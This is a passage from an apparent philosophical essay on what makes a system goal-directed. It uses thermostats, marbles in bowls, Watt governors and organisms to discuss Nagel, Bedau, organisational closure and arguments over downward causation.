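The second result, the internal model principle, comes from 1976 work by the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham, and is more specific about what is inside a controller. In its basic form it applies to linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes. If a feedback controller removes the error completely, and still does so when the properties of the system change slightly, it must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. For a constant disturbance, the copy is a running total, which keeps its value when nothing is added to it. This is the memory that the integral thermostat needed. A disturbance that grows steadily requires a second running total, and one that rises and falls every 24 hours requires an oscillator with the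 same period.

The copy reproduces only the disturbance's pattern over time. A running total corrects equally well for a cold day, an open window or a weak heater, without distinguishing between them. Alicea and colleagues describe the internal model as an observer that supervises the loop, but the principle requires neither such an observer nor a separate signal for the target. The water tank with its tap and pump would satisfy it for constant disturbances.

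The principle also does not apply to a system that allows a lasting error. The Watt governor is such a system, and so is the body's temperature control if Mitchell and colleagues are right. A healthy person's steady temperature therefore does not prove that the body contains an internal model of its surroundings or a signal for 37 degrees.

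## What separates a goal from a resting point

Hardly anyone would say that a marble in a bowl has a goal, yet it returns to the bottom from any side, much as a homing missile returns to its course after a gust of wind. If the bowl's curve has a radius of 10 centimetres and a steady draught pushes the marble sideways with a force of a tenth of its weight, the marble settles about 1 centimetre from the bottom and stays there until the draught stops. A proportional thermostat similarly holds a room slightly below its setpoint on a cold day.

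Every account that defines a goal as a state a system tends to restore has trouble excluding the marble. Pendulums, stretched springs and cooling cups of coffee also return to some state after a disturbance. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992) uses the term "equilibrium problem" for the task of finding a condition that excludes these cases but keeps genuinely goal-directed systems. Bedau argues that no description of a system's causal workings can supply that condition.

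The philosopher Ernest Nagel, who defended the kind of account that Bedau attacks, admitted that if we accept that marbles have goals, the term would apply to "well nigh all processes" and so distinguish nothing. Bedau adds that broken systems would have the wrong goals. Suppose a knock bends a thermostat's thermometer so that the room reliably returns to 25 degrees with the dial at 20. An account based only on what the system restores would give it a goal of 25, but most people would say that it was failing to reach 20.

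### Nagel's requirements

Nagel's 1961 account, revised in 1977, starts from two features of behaviour. A system is plastic if it can reach the same state by different paths or from different starting points. It is persistent if it adjusts to events that would otherwise keep it from that state. *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock, 2024) illustrates both with a bacterium swimming towards food. Wherever the bacterium enters the region where the food has spread, it moves on average towards higher concentrations, and it recovers when the water deflects it. A thrown ball lacks persistence because it does not return to its original path after a gust blows it sideways.

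Nagel also gave a more formal definition, which *Teleology* sets out. Suppose a system is in state *G*, and one of its parts changes in a way that would take the system out of *G* if nothing else changed. Nagel calls this a primary variation. The system is directed towards *G* if its other parts then change in ways that keep it in *G* or return it there. In his main example, *G* is blood that is about 90 per cent water. The kidneys remove water faster after a long drink, and the muscles release more water into the blood after heavy sweating. Some systems can compensate for a wider range of primary variations than others, so Nagel allowed that goal-directedness comes in degrees.

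The marble is plastic and persistent too, so Nagel added a third requirement, that the system's governing variables be independent. Within limits, any value of one must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. The marble seems to fail this test, since its distance from the bottom of the bowl fixes the force that pulls it back. Nagel thought the Watt governor passed, because no law of nature links the engine's speed to the angle of the governor's arms. If someone disconnects the governor, the engine can run at any speed with the arms at any angle.

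Lee and McShea, in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, explain the same contrast in terms of coordinated parts. When a ship moves, its sound reaches a homing torpedo from a new angle, and several parts respond in turn until the rudder restores the torpedo's course. Nagel found no such sequence in the marble. The requirement is still hard to apply, and Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls it "somewhat obscure". Nagel didn't make clear which variables had to be independent of which.

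### Six repairs and their counterexamples

Bedau considers the possible readings of Nagel's requirement and some further revisions to it. For each version, he looks for a system that meets the requirement but has no goal.

On the simplest reading, at least two independent variables must govern the system. An idealised pendulum doesn't meet this condition. A pendulum hanging from a rubber band does, because the band's length changes with the air temperature, and so does one hanging from a balloon, because gravity weakens slightly as the balloon rises. Temperature and air pressure are independent of gravity, yet neither pendulum seems to have a goal. Bedau points out that most real pendulums would also meet the condition, because air resistance and other outside influences affect them.

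A defender could reply that these extra variables do nothing to restore the pendulum's position, and could require a goal-directed system to have at least two independent restoring forces. The blood has two, one from the kidneys and one from the muscles, while the rubber and balloon pendulums have only gravity. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back, but adding the magnet doesn't give the pendulum a goal either.

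The third repair, which requires the restoring forces to be coordinated, would exclude Nagel's own main example. Gravity and magnetism are not coordinated in this sense, but neither are the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the concentration of water in the blood.

The fourth repair requires the disturbing forces to be independent of the restoring forces. This rules out all the pendulums, because the force that pulls a bob back depends on how far something has pushed it. But it also rules out almost everything that does have a goal. A working control system has to match its response to the disturbance, and the more closely it does so, the less independent the two are.

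In 1977, Nagel revised his account to try to allow for this. He required the disturbing and restoring forces to be independent of each other except for the balance that the system itself brings about. In the engine with a governor, that balance depends on how the parts are connected and disappears when the governor is unhooked. Bedau replies that the same is true of the marble in the bowl. If the bowl shatters, nothing balances a push on the marble, so that balance also depended on the structure of the system.

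The last repair, which Bedau takes from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, is to require that the causal connection between disturbance and restoration not be simple and direct. Bedau responds with an absurd machine that meets this condition but is still a pendulum. A steel bob hangs from a rubber band above an electromagnet, a distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge determines the temperature of the rubber.

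Bedau concludes that goal-directed systems differ in kind from other systems, and that no amount of added complexity can produce the difference. His examples don't establish this much. In each one, he adds a part to a pendulum and invites the reader to agree that the part makes no difference. But an engineer could turn a pendulum into a homing missile through a long series of small additions, and Bedau accepts that a guided missile is goal-directed. Even if no single addition seems to matter, a particular arrangement of them might. He refers to another of his papers for a general argument against every condition of this kind, but the pendulum examples are evidence only against the six conditions he tried.

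### Whether a sensor and comparator would help

The cyberneticists had hoped to explain goals without assuming any, and a condition on a system's causal workings would do this. *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness* (1976) notes that most philosophers who had worked on the subject shared this aim.

The most promising condition is that the system has a negative feedback mechanism with something like a sensor. *Teleology* describes how some cyberneticists required this. None of Bedau's pendulums has such a mechanism, and neither does a marble in a bowl. Bedau mentions accounts based on internal feedback only in a note, where he says that similar conclusions apply to them but does not work through an example.

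When someone unhooks a steam engine's governor, the engine keeps running and the governor's arms, if they still turn with it, continue to rise and fall with its speed, but the governor no longer corrects that speed. For a marble in a bowl, the response to position can't be disconnected from the restoring force, because the slope that depends on the marble's position is also what pushes it back. Powers's test for the controlled variable ends by blocking the system's ability to sense the quantity, and the marble has no sensing to block. This also gives Nagel an answer to the objection about the shattered bowl. Breaking the bowl removes the restoring force itself, whereas unhooking the governor leaves the steam supply in place and only stops it from varying with the engine's speed.

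A system with a separate sensor can also respond wrongly to a false reading, as a thermostat near a fireplace can, whereas a marble rolling to rest has no sensor and cannot go wrong in this way.

Requiring a sensor excludes some systems that have feedback. If fusion in the sun's core speeds up, the core heats and expands, the expansion cools it, and fusion slows down again. This is negative feedback with a supply of energy far larger than any disturbance, but no separate part of the sun measures the rate of fusion. Requiring a comparator, however, seems too strict. The Watt governor has no part that represents a desired speed, and if Mitchell and colleagues are right, the body has no signal for its normal temperature, so the requirement would exclude two standard examples of goal-directed systems.

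The word "sensor" may reintroduce the idea of purpose, since a thermometer is usually defined as something for measuring temperature. Wimsatt's complaint that philosophers had relied on an intuitive notion of feedback applies here too. But we can define a sensor physically, as any part whose state depends on the controlled variable, that regulates energy from another source, and that someone could disconnect without removing that source.

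Bedau could still devise a pendulum that meets the sensor condition. Suppose a camera measures the bob's angle and switches electromagnets that hold it 5 degrees to the left of vertical, and suppose that this apparatus came together by accident and benefits nobody. Whether it has a goal is much less obvious than it was for the magnetic pendulum. An observer who assumed that the apparatus was holding the bob at 5 degrees could predict its response to most pushes, and that covering the camera would stop it. The sensor condition therefore deals with all the counterexamples Bedau gave, but it leaves open whether the 5 degrees is a goal or only a setting.

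### Accepting the marble as a minimal case

In *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, Babcock and McShea (2023) instead count the marble as goal-directed, though only minimally. In their theory, an object is guided towards its goal by a larger structure that surrounds it, which they call a field. The Earth's magnetic field guides a sea turtle to the beach where it hatched, the sound around a ship guides a torpedo, and the sloping bank of a lake guides rainwater into the lake. Because the field is present wherever the object goes, it can redirect the object after a deviation, which explains persistence. It can also direct the object from any starting point, which explains plasticity.

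A dung beetle rolls its ball of dung in a straight line away from the pile so that other beetles can't steal it. Researchers fitted some beetles with small shields that blocked their view of the night sky. These beetles became disoriented, while beetles that could see the Milky Way kept to straight paths. The beetles couldn't stay on course using only what was inside them, so an account that looks only at a system's internal parts leaves out something that the behaviour depends on.

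Babcock and McShea go further and claim that it is "always and only the field that directs". The torpedo is a counterexample. If someone reverses the connections to its rudder, the same sound field will guide it away from the ship. The field explains how the torpedo can recover its course from anywhere within earshot, but the internal wiring does some of the directing too, because it determines whether that course leads towards the ship or away from it.

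The theory also needs a way to measure degrees of goal-directedness. The range of disturbances a system can overcome is not enough, since a boulder in a large crater can recover from a displacement of hundreds of metres, while a torpedo may lose a ship that moves slightly out of range. Babcock and McShea say the marble ranks low because it is so simple. But if complexity raises the rank, Bedau's pendulum with the waterfall and the bridge should rank high. To avoid this, they would have to count only complexity that helps correct deviations, which would again shift the focus to sensors and the parts that respond to them.

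McShea and Babcock accept that their concept of a field is permissive, but reply that the concept of a mechanism is just as permissive and scientists find it useful. Their theory excludes the thrown ball, so Nagel's fear that the term would cover everything was exaggerated. They also reject the assumption that teleology is all or nothing, with living things on one side and everything else on the other.

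Okasha questions whether "goal-directed" picks out an objective property, a doubt that affects both sides. He notes that it is not a technical term in biology, and that Nagel and the biologist Ernst Mayr assumed they already knew which processes were goal-directed, apart from a few problem cases, and tested their definitions against that list. If he is right to doubt this, the intuition that marbles have no goals cannot refute a theory on its own. The sensor condition is easier to defend because it marks a difference that doesn't depend on intuition, namely whether there is a signal that an experimenter can falsify or block.

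### Whether a goal has to benefit something

The bowl and marble can also acquire a purpose without any change in how they work. Bedau imagines a creature that keeps its balance using an organ in which a marble-like object rests in a bowl-like one. He also imagines people who check how stable a surface is by setting a bowl and marble on it. In both cases the marble moves as before, but it now has a function and is part of a goal-directed system. Bedau infers that value was missing from the original case, since the marble's return to the bottom of the bowl did no good to anyone or anything.

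Someone might object that the creature and the people give the system a goal by making it more complex. Bedau answers with the example of a solar system with planets, rings, moons and comets. Any simple system that settles into equilibrium could be part of that solar system, but this would not give a goal to either the simple system or the solar system.

He rejects the view that a system has a goal when people take an interest in what it does, for three reasons. It would mean that no goals existed before humans did. People take no interest in the goals of most organisms, including species that nobody has discovered. And someone might care a great deal whether a marble returned to the bottom of a bowl without giving the marble a goal.

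Bedau uses "good for" to mean promoting the interests of something that can be better or worse off, whatever anyone else thinks of it. Water is good for a plant in this sense, but not for the whirlpool in an emptying bath, which has no interests even though it would disappear without water. Bedau treats value as necessary for having a goal, but not sufficient. He also allows the value to be only intended or believed, so a machine can meet this condition even if its maker wrongly expected it to be useful.

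The imagined organ supports a weaker conclusion than the one Bedau draws. *Teleology* distinguishes functions from goals, and points out that a coat peg has a function when somebody uses it but is far too simple to have a goal. The marble in the organ contributes to the creature's goal of staying upright, but it still only rolls downhill, so adding a benefit may have given it a function without making its own behaviour goal-directed.

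A behaviour's goal can also differ from its benefit. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that move up and down during the day. Wright held that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which experimenters can confirm with artificial lamps. According to Okasha, the benefit is probably something correlated with the light level, such as avoiding predators. If an experimenter placed a lamp so that the plankton swam towards a predator, they would still be pursuing the same light level, even though this harmed them. Similarly, the beavers that piled mud on a loudspeaker did not benefit from silencing it.

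Bedau could reply that such behaviour usually benefits plankton and beavers, even if it doesn't in the experiment. This is reasonable, but it makes the goal depend on what happens in normal conditions or what happened in the past. It also means that knowing the benefit does little to identify which goal the animal has. Moving a lamp shows that plankton respond to light, which we couldn't learn just from knowing that they benefit from escaping predators.

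A more general objection is that explaining goals in terms of value may be circular. Many philosophers since Aristotle have explained what is good for a thing by its natural end, so if a goal is whatever is good for the thing, goals are being explained by goals. Bedau answers that his account could be circular only if combined with such a theory of value, and that other theories are available. Even when the two are combined, the details might avoid a circle. If they did not, he says, the two theories could still be informative together, because someone can understand what a goal is without having noticed that it involves value.

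The last of these replies abandons the cyberneticists' project, since treating goals and goods as a package does not explain either in other terms. Bedau acknowledges that his suggestion may mean giving up purely descriptive science. The first reply is better, but it depends on a theory of value that he doesn't provide. He says that plants have interests and whirlpools do not, and that explaining why would require such a theory.

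### Serving a purpose and having one

In a 1953 essay, Hans Jonas accused the cyberneticists of confusing serving a purpose with having one. A torpedo serves the purpose of the people who launch it, and its steering does not make that purpose its own. Jonas noted that a machine still exists when it is switched off, whereas an organism has to stay active to exist, so it has something at stake in what it does.

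Hverven and Netland (2021), in *Projection or encounter?*, reconstruct Jonas's wider case. Jonas held that natural science excludes purposes as a matter of method, and that this does not show there are none. He also thought evolution made it implausible that purpose appeared suddenly in humans, and he treated metabolism, the chemical activity by which an organism sustains itself, as the mark of a purposive being. But if gradual descent counts against drawing a sharp boundary at humans, a gradual origin of life would seem to count against drawing one at metabolism.

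Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, turn Jonas's contrast into a definition. They begin with constraints, which they define as conditions that limit or channel a process while remaining unchanged over the time it takes. A slope constrains a ball rolling down it. An enzyme constrains the reaction it speeds up, because the reaction does not consume the enzyme. The ball does nothing to produce or maintain the slope, but an organism's enzymes, vessels and membranes depend on processes that other parts of the organism channel. For example, the heart pumps blood, and the circulation keeps the whole organism alive, including the heart.

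Mossio and Bich use the word "closure" for an arrangement in which a set of constraints maintain one another. They identify the goal of such a system with the conditions of its own existence, which its activity helps to maintain. The system has to behave in certain ways or cease to exist, and this gives it a standard of success. A goal of this kind is intrinsic, whereas the goal of an artefact such as a knife is extrinsic, because it comes from a maker or user and has nothing to do with keeping the knife in existence.

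The account excludes the marble because rolling maintains neither the marble nor the bowl. Mossio and Bich think cybernetics missed this link between a system's goal and its self-maintenance. Cybernetics defines a system's goal as the range within which the system keeps some variable, whether a designer chose that range or the system would die outside it. A torpedo is an extreme example of a system whose goal doesn't maintain it, since it destroys itself when it succeeds.

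A circle of causes is not enough for closure. In the water cycle, rain feeds rivers, rivers feed lakes and seas, and their water evaporates to form new clouds. Some philosophers conclude that the cycle is teleological, and *Teleology* allows that it might be. Mossio and Bich disagree, because the slope of the land channels the water and the cycle does not produce the land. A river does cut its own bed, but the cycle would continue even if it didn't.

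A candle flame is a harder case. It keeps itself hot enough to burn, vaporises its own fuel, and creates a current of air that brings in oxygen and carries away waste. Philosophers disagree about whether flames and similar structures constrain themselves or whether outside conditions fully determine what they do. Mossio and Bich accept that if flames constrain themselves, they have a minimal intrinsic purpose, though they lack the organisation found in living things. Their account therefore has a problem case like the marble, a simple physical system that may meet the definition although few people would say it has a goal.

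Bedau uses the example of a whirlpool, a pattern that, like a flame, lasts only while matter and energy flow through it. He thought it obvious that continued existence was not good for a whirlpool, so he would ask why it should be good for an organism. "The system must do this or it will cease to exist" is a statement about causes. It becomes a standard for judging the system only if ceasing to exist counts as a failure, and that does not seem to follow from how the constraints are organised. Mossio and Bich can reply that an organism, unlike a whirlpool, makes many of the conditions on which it depends. This is a real difference in how the two persist, but it does not explain why persisting is good for the organism.

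Many goals also have little to do with survival. A salmon that swims upstream to spawn may die there, and a hunger striker refuses food. Mossio and Bich allow that closure might occur in systems larger than a single organism, such as a symbiosis or an ecosystem. This could help explain the salmon's goal if its descendants count as part of the system, but the hunger striker's goal would still need a different explanation.

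### Borrowed goals

Nahas argues that the cyberneticists failed because they left out the agent. In his view, a goal must originate in an agent and belong to that agent, and an artefact's function is whatever it contributes to some agent's goal. If so, it is a mistake to explain organisms by comparing them with thermostats and torpedoes, because the purposes of these machines depend on the purposes of living agents.

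Nahas also finds that the organisational account explains too few kinds of goals. It concentrates on how purposive systems are physically possible, and explains less about the variety of things that organisms pursue. He prefers to describe agents as systems that pursue a way of life, which shows in how their many activities fit together over a lifetime. This suits the salmon, since spawning is part of its way of life, even if it is the last part. But to pursue something is already to have a goal. This doesn't contradict Nahas's account, since he does not set out to reduce goals to something else, but it makes the account less helpful for deciding whether an unfamiliar system is an agent. He acknowledges a related risk with the ecological theory of agency he builds on, which is that it may be unclear when the theory applies.

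His argument is persuasive about where a thermostat's setting comes from, since thermostats exist only because people wanted warm rooms. But it doesn't show that the thermostat's behaviour depends on those people once it is running. If the owners move away and leave the power on, the thermostat will keep heating the empty house to 20 degrees. It will respond to an open window as before, and someone who knows the setting can still predict the temperature. Rosenblueth and Wiener's example of a weapon that chases unintended targets shows that a machine can even pursue something nobody wanted.

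A borrowed goal can direct behaviour as effectively as one that a system has for its own sake. The goal's owner matters more when something goes wrong. If a thermostat set to 20 degrees has a bent thermometer, it can hold the room at 25 while the sensor reads close to 20, so the loop is still in balance. The mechanism explains why the room stays at 25, but this is a fault only if someone wanted the room cooler.

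## Whether a goal constrains the processes beneath it

A heater controlled by a thermostat set to 20 degrees works harder on cold days than on mild ones, by roughly the amounts needed to keep the room near 20, no matter who chose the setting. On the constraint view, this happens because the goal limits and directs what the heater and the other parts do. On the deflationary view, the same facts involve only parts acting on one another. Comparing the two views requires a definition of "constraint" that excludes some things.

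### What counts as a constraint

*Origins of biological teleology* (García-Valdecasas and Deacon, 2024) uses "constraint" to mean a reduction in the number of ways a physical process can vary. Steam released into open air spreads in every direction, while steam in a cylinder can only push the piston. The cylinder supplies no energy, but without it the steam would do no useful work. The paper draws on the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who argued in 1968 that two principles govern machines and living things: the laws of physics and chemistry, and the boundary conditions within which those laws operate. When a machine breaks down, only the boundary conditions change.

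The theoretical biologist Howard Pattee drew a similar contrast between laws, which hold everywhere and can't be altered, and constraints, which are local structures that could have been different. He also observed that calling something a constraint means describing it in less detail than the process it acts on. For example, the atoms in a cylinder wall recoil slightly when steam strikes them, but an engineer ignores the recoil and treats the wall as a fixed boundary.

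Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, add that a constraint must affect a process without itself changing while the process runs. Mossio and Bich also use this condition. An enzyme that the cell replaces within days can still constrain a single reaction. Coal in a boiler fails the condition because it affects the steam only by burning up.

Over a cold afternoon, the position of a thermostat's dial affects the heating and doesn't change, so it constrains the heating. The sensor's reading and the heater's output change from minute to minute, so they belong to the process. Over a year, the dial's position belongs to the process too, because the owners turn it down every spring. Similarly, the person who moved a cursor rhythmically in Powers's experiment had a reference that was nearly constant over a tenth of a second, but not over a minute.

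A setpoint can therefore easily meet the definition, but so can loft insulation, which nobody would call a goal. Anyone who holds the constraint view has to show that a goal constrains in a way that insulation does not, and that the goal belongs to the whole system rather than being one of its parts.

### Feedback control as downward causation

*Biological Relativity Requires Circular Causality but Not Symmetry of Causation* defines downward causation as the constraints that higher levels impose on lower ones by determining many of their initial and boundary conditions. Ellis thinks feedback control works differently because it makes the initial conditions irrelevant. He therefore classes it, among his five kinds of top-down causation, as a separate kind from that found in a computer running a program, where structure and initial conditions together determine the outcome.

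To show that causation is top-down, Ellis changes a higher-level condition and looks for changes at the lower level. For example, compressing a gas makes its molecules move faster, and turning a thermostat from 20 to 21 degrees increases the current in the heater. He then looks for an equivalence class, a set of lower-level states that correspond to one higher-level state and lead to the same higher-level result. Countless arrangements of air molecules make a room 18 degrees, and a thermostat set to 20 will warm the room from almost any of them.

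Ellis also argues that some higher-level causes are not averages of anything lower down. Temperature is an average over molecules, but the rules of chess, which control how the pieces move, are not an average over the pieces. A goal is like the rules of chess, since averaging over a cold room would not produce the setpoint of 20. *Efficient, Formal, Material, and Final Causes in Biology and Technology* classes feedback control as formal causation, Aristotle's term for explaining a thing by its form. In its thermostat example, the heater runs until the gap between the desired and measured temperatures falls below a set threshold.

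This is a good reason to distinguish the goal from the state of the air, but a weaker reason to place the goal at a higher level, because anyone can read the 20 off a single part, the dial.

Butterfield (2011), in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, translates Ellis's account into mathematics by describing a system in two ways. The detailed description lists every possible state and gives a rule that takes each state to the next. The coarse description sorts those states into cells, such as "between 19 and 20 degrees". The descriptions mesh if all the states in any one cell move to the same next cell, because the coarse description then has its own rule. Butterfield represents feedback control as a coarse rule that sends every cell to the desired one. The heated room fits this if the desired cell runs from 19 to 20 degrees, since the room settled within that range on all three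 days compared earlier.

Whether the descriptions mesh depends on the choice of cells. Suppose two rooms both average 18 degrees, but in one of them a fire keeps the thermostat at 25. The heater stays off in that room and runs in the other, so the average temperature does not determine whether the heater runs. The cells have to reflect what the sensor detects. An investigator can therefore get Ellis's equivalence classes wrong, which supports his claim that they are more than a convenient way of talking.

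However, Butterfield's rule does not distinguish control from coming to rest. A marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, so the bowl also sends every cell to a single cell. At the detailed level, the rule requires only that each state eventually lead to the desired cell, with no further influence from the higher level. Butterfield accepts top-down causation and does not take this as an argument against it. He deliberately leaves aside what causation involves beyond one quantity's dependence on another.

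### Goals that no single part contains

A thermostat is a poor example for the constraint view, because its makers put the goal into one part. *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality* (Deacon and García-Valdecasas, 2023) accepts that thermostats and governors are directed towards a value, but looks for the basis of purpose in chemistry. It requires a purposeful process to do work against what would otherwise happen, and to do so for some recipient's benefit. A heater works against the cooling of a room, but the householder benefits.

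Their main example is the autogen, a hypothetical particle resembling a very simple virus. García-Valdecasas and Deacon describe how it would work:

1. Two catalysts each speed up the production of the other from molecules in the surroundings, so both multiply.
2. The reactions also release a by-product whose molecules tend to join into a closed shell.
3. Shells grow fastest where the catalysts are most active, so a shell is likely to enclose some of them. The reactions then stop.
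4. If something breaks the shell, the catalysts meet fresh molecules, start multiplying again and produce the material for a new shell.

Either process alone would soon end. The catalysts would drift apart, and the growing shells would use up the molecules they are made from. When linked, each process provides conditions the other needs. García-Valdecasas and Deacon call this mutual dependence a "hologenic" constraint. It can outlast all the original molecules, and they argue that it represents the state to which the particle returns. They compare it to a driver's intention to reach the other side of town, which rules out many turnings without specifying a route. Such a constraint affects which work gets done but does no work itself, so it does not have to add a force to those physics already recognises.

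Deacon has developed the autogen since 2006, and it is still a thought experiment, although he and García-Valdecasas believe chemists could build one. A working example would show that a system can restore itself because of a relation between two processes, without any part that represents the restored state. The example would be less convincing as evidence of representation. García-Valdecasas and Deacon say that the autogen discriminates between being intact and being damaged, which requires an ability to compare the two. But when the shell breaks, molecules enter and the reactions resume, and none of the four steps involves a comparison.

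Barandiaran and Rama make a similar proposal about behaviour in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. A ball may start to roll because something hits it or because the surface under it tilts. Once the surface has tilted, the slope guides the ball, and whatever caused the tilt no longer matters. Barandiaran and Rama think a goal is more like the slope than the hit. They call goals second-order constraints because goals arise from many smaller constraints in the brain, body and surroundings and shape how these work together.

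In one of Barandiaran and Rama's examples, someone who wants a glass of ginger ale needs both a glass and the drink. The glass could come from a kitchen cabinet or a friend. If there is no ginger ale, iced tea might still serve the larger goal of welcoming a guest. No single movement is the goal, and they consider it a category mistake to look for one.

They also recognise that a goal cannot simply be an attractor, a state towards which a system tends to move. If it were, nobody could fail, because wherever they ended up would have been their goal, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. In their account, a goal has to start an action, guide it around obstacles, and stop driving the agent's behaviour once the agent succeeds or sensibly gives up.

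Barandiaran and Rama's final version of the image replaces the tilted surface with an elastic blanket that changes shape as the ball rolls over it, because actions alter the conditions for later actions. This causes a difficulty, since a goal that changes as quickly as the behaviour does not meet Montévil and Mossio's condition. They could reply that wanting a drink lasts for minutes while each reach of the hand takes about a second. That is plausible for ginger ale, but an investigator would have to check it for other goals.

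### The loop unrolled in time

The rolling ball responds only to the part of the blanket it is touching. A little arithmetic shows that the heated room is also a series of local steps. Suppose that at each step the heater's output moves a fraction *k* of the way from its present value to the value the thermostat calls for, *G*(*r* − *q*):

new *o* = *o* + *k*[*G*(*r* − *q*) − *o*]

As before, *q* = *o* + *d*. Let *x* be the difference between the room's present temperature and the steady temperature, (*Gr* + *d*)/(1 + *G*). The present output differs from its steady value by the same *x*, while the output called for differs from that value by −*Gx*. The gap between them is therefore (1 + *G*)*x*, and the heater closes a fraction *k* of it:

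new *x* = *x* − *k*(1 + *G*)*x* = [1 − *k*(1 + *G*)]*x*

With a gain of 30, each step multiplies the difference by 1 − 31*k*. The table shows the room's temperature for a setpoint of 20 and an unheated temperature of 5, with a heater that starts at zero and can also cool.

| Step | *k* = 0.01 | *k* = 1/31 | *k* = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 19.5 | 41.0 |
| 2 | 12.6 | 19.5 | −12.3 |
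| 3 | 14.7 | 19.5 | 66.6 |
| 4 | 16.2 | 19.5 | −50.1 |

As noted earlier, the room settles only if *k* is below 2/31, or about 0.065. Above that, each swing is larger than the last.

Each of these steps is ordinary cause and effect. In the column for 0.01, a reading of 5 makes the heater supply 4.5 degrees of warming, a hundredth of what the thermostat calls for, and the room warms to 9.5. That new reading then determines the next error. The final 19.5 is not an input to any step, and no event causes itself. A diagram of the loop looks circular only because it leaves out time.

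The table also counts against Ellis's claim that the goal determines the outcome. All three columns have the same goal, but in one of them the room's temperature never settles. The setpoint helps determine the temperature at which the room would settle, while *G* and *k* determine whether it settles.

An advocate of the constraint view can point out that the setpoint of 20 contributes to every step without changing, as the definition of a constraint requires. Whether the room settles depends on 1 − *k*(1 + *G*), which combines facts about the thermostat, the heater and the room, so it is not a property of any single part. Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013) argue more generally that the relations among a configuration's constituents give it irreducible properties, and that these properties give it causal powers of its own, some of which it exerts as constraints.

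Craver and Bechtel assume that an organised mechanism can do things its parts could not do singly. Unassembled thermostat parts, for example, would not keep a room warm. They deny only that the organised whole acts on its parts in addition to the parts acting on one another.

### Influence from one part to another

Applying Ellis's test to the thermostat means turning the dial and observing the parts connected to it. The dial is itself a small part of the thermostat, so any influence the goal has can run from one part to the next.

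The same is true when one loop sets another's reference, as in Powers's hierarchy. Suppose a second controller monitors the heating bill and lowers the thermostat's setting from 20 to 18 when spending is too high. The second controller has authority over the thermostat, but it exercises that authority by sending a signal down a wire, and the thermostat is not one of its parts.

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026) defend downward causation in *Whole-to-parts causation mechanism*, but they concede that the motor cortex controlling the muscles is not a whole acting on its parts, because the two are physically separate. They also exclude reference values that come from outside a system, which rules out the thermostat and most of Powers's hierarchy as examples of whole-to-parts causation.

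Ohmura and Kuniyoshi propose that the brain contains groups of neurons that act as mathematical functions, and that it adjusts the connections inside each group until the functions together satisfy an equation. Suppose that one function doubles a number, another adds *w*, and the equation requires them to give the same result in either order. Doubling first gives 2*x* + *w*, while adding first gives 2*x* + 2*w*, so the error is *w*. If each correction halves *w*, an error of 4 falls to 2, then to 1, and eventually almost to zero. Neither function has an error by itself, so they conclude that the error exists only at the higher level of the equation, although the corrections happen inside the groups.

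The error depends on both functions, but something in the brain would have to run them in both orders and compare the results. Whatever did this would be another physical part, acting on the connections in the ordinary way. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi also acknowledge that changing the equation would require additional circuits outside the hierarchy of whole and parts, and they take no position on what ultimately exists.

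Craver and Bechtel's general method for translating top-down claims is to split each one into a claim about what the whole consists of and a claim about causes at a single level. In one of their examples, a vendor pushes a cart full of hotdogs to a street corner. The hotdogs arrive because they are in the cart, so moving the cart and moving the hotdogs are the same work. Similarly, if the heater came on because the room's goal rose to 21, the rise in the goal consisted of the dial turning, which caused the heater to come on.

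Craver and Bechtel also argue that the relation between a whole and its parts is unlike causation because it is symmetrical. Neuroscientists can give someone a task and watch a brain region, or stimulate the region and watch what the person does. Causes usually work in one direction. The height of the sun determines the length of a shadow, for example, but lengthening the shadow doesn't raise the sun. Craver and Bechtel say that none of their arguments is decisive. The translation is their best evidence, because an engineer who accepted it would still have everything needed to repair the thermostat.

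### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that higher-level causes add nothing to what lower-level causes already do. *How causal is "circular causality"?* (Schmietendorf, 2026) explains the general form of the argument, which assumes that every lower-level event with a sufficient cause has a sufficient lower-level cause. If the current in a heater rises, for example, the state of the comparator and the wiring is enough to explain it. If the goal is also a cause, and is something beyond those parts, then either the rise has two sufficient causes or the goal overrides the laws that govern the parts.

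Schmietendorf also describes the objection that downward causation is circular. The neuroscientist Roger Sperry had used the example of a vortex, in which moving water makes the vortex and the vortex at the same time makes the water move in a circle. But if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C, so the water's motion would cause itself.

The unrolled loop avoids the circularity because the temperature at one step affects the output at the next. According to Schmietendorf, Bedau defends a mild form of downward causation along these lines. In this form, a large-scale state affects the parts only at later times and consists entirely of smaller-scale causes. An advocate of the deflationary view could accept this form without changing that view.

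Some advocates of constraints reject the exclusion argument's premise. They hold that lower-level laws leave several outcomes open and that higher-level conditions determine which one occurs. Schmietendorf considers this speculative without further evidence. The heated room does not support this view, because *r*, *G*, *k*, *d* and the present output together determine the next temperature. Ellis attributes part of the openness this view requires to the way a system is structured, but *G* and *k* already describe the room's structure.

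However, the exclusion argument seems to imply that a comparator can't cause anything either, because the motions of its atoms are sufficient for whatever it does. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi report the objection that Kim's position leaves causal power only to fundamental particles. Craver and Bechtel avoid this problem by assuming that higher-level causes exist and denying only that they act between levels. Their part-to-part argument is therefore a better basis for the deflationary view, which requires comparators and heaters to be causes.

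### Goals as difference-makers

One position between the two views starts from the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, in which one thing causes another if intervening to change the first would change the second. By this standard, a thermostat's setpoint is a cause of the room's temperature, since raising it makes the room warmer.

Butterfield describes how Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober use an account of this kind against Kim. To test whether something makes a difference, an investigator changes it while holding fixed any common cause of it and its supposed effect. Kim's argument seems to require testing what the higher-level state contributes while its physical basis also stays the same. For a thermostat, that would mean changing the setpoint without changing anything that embodies it, which is impossible.

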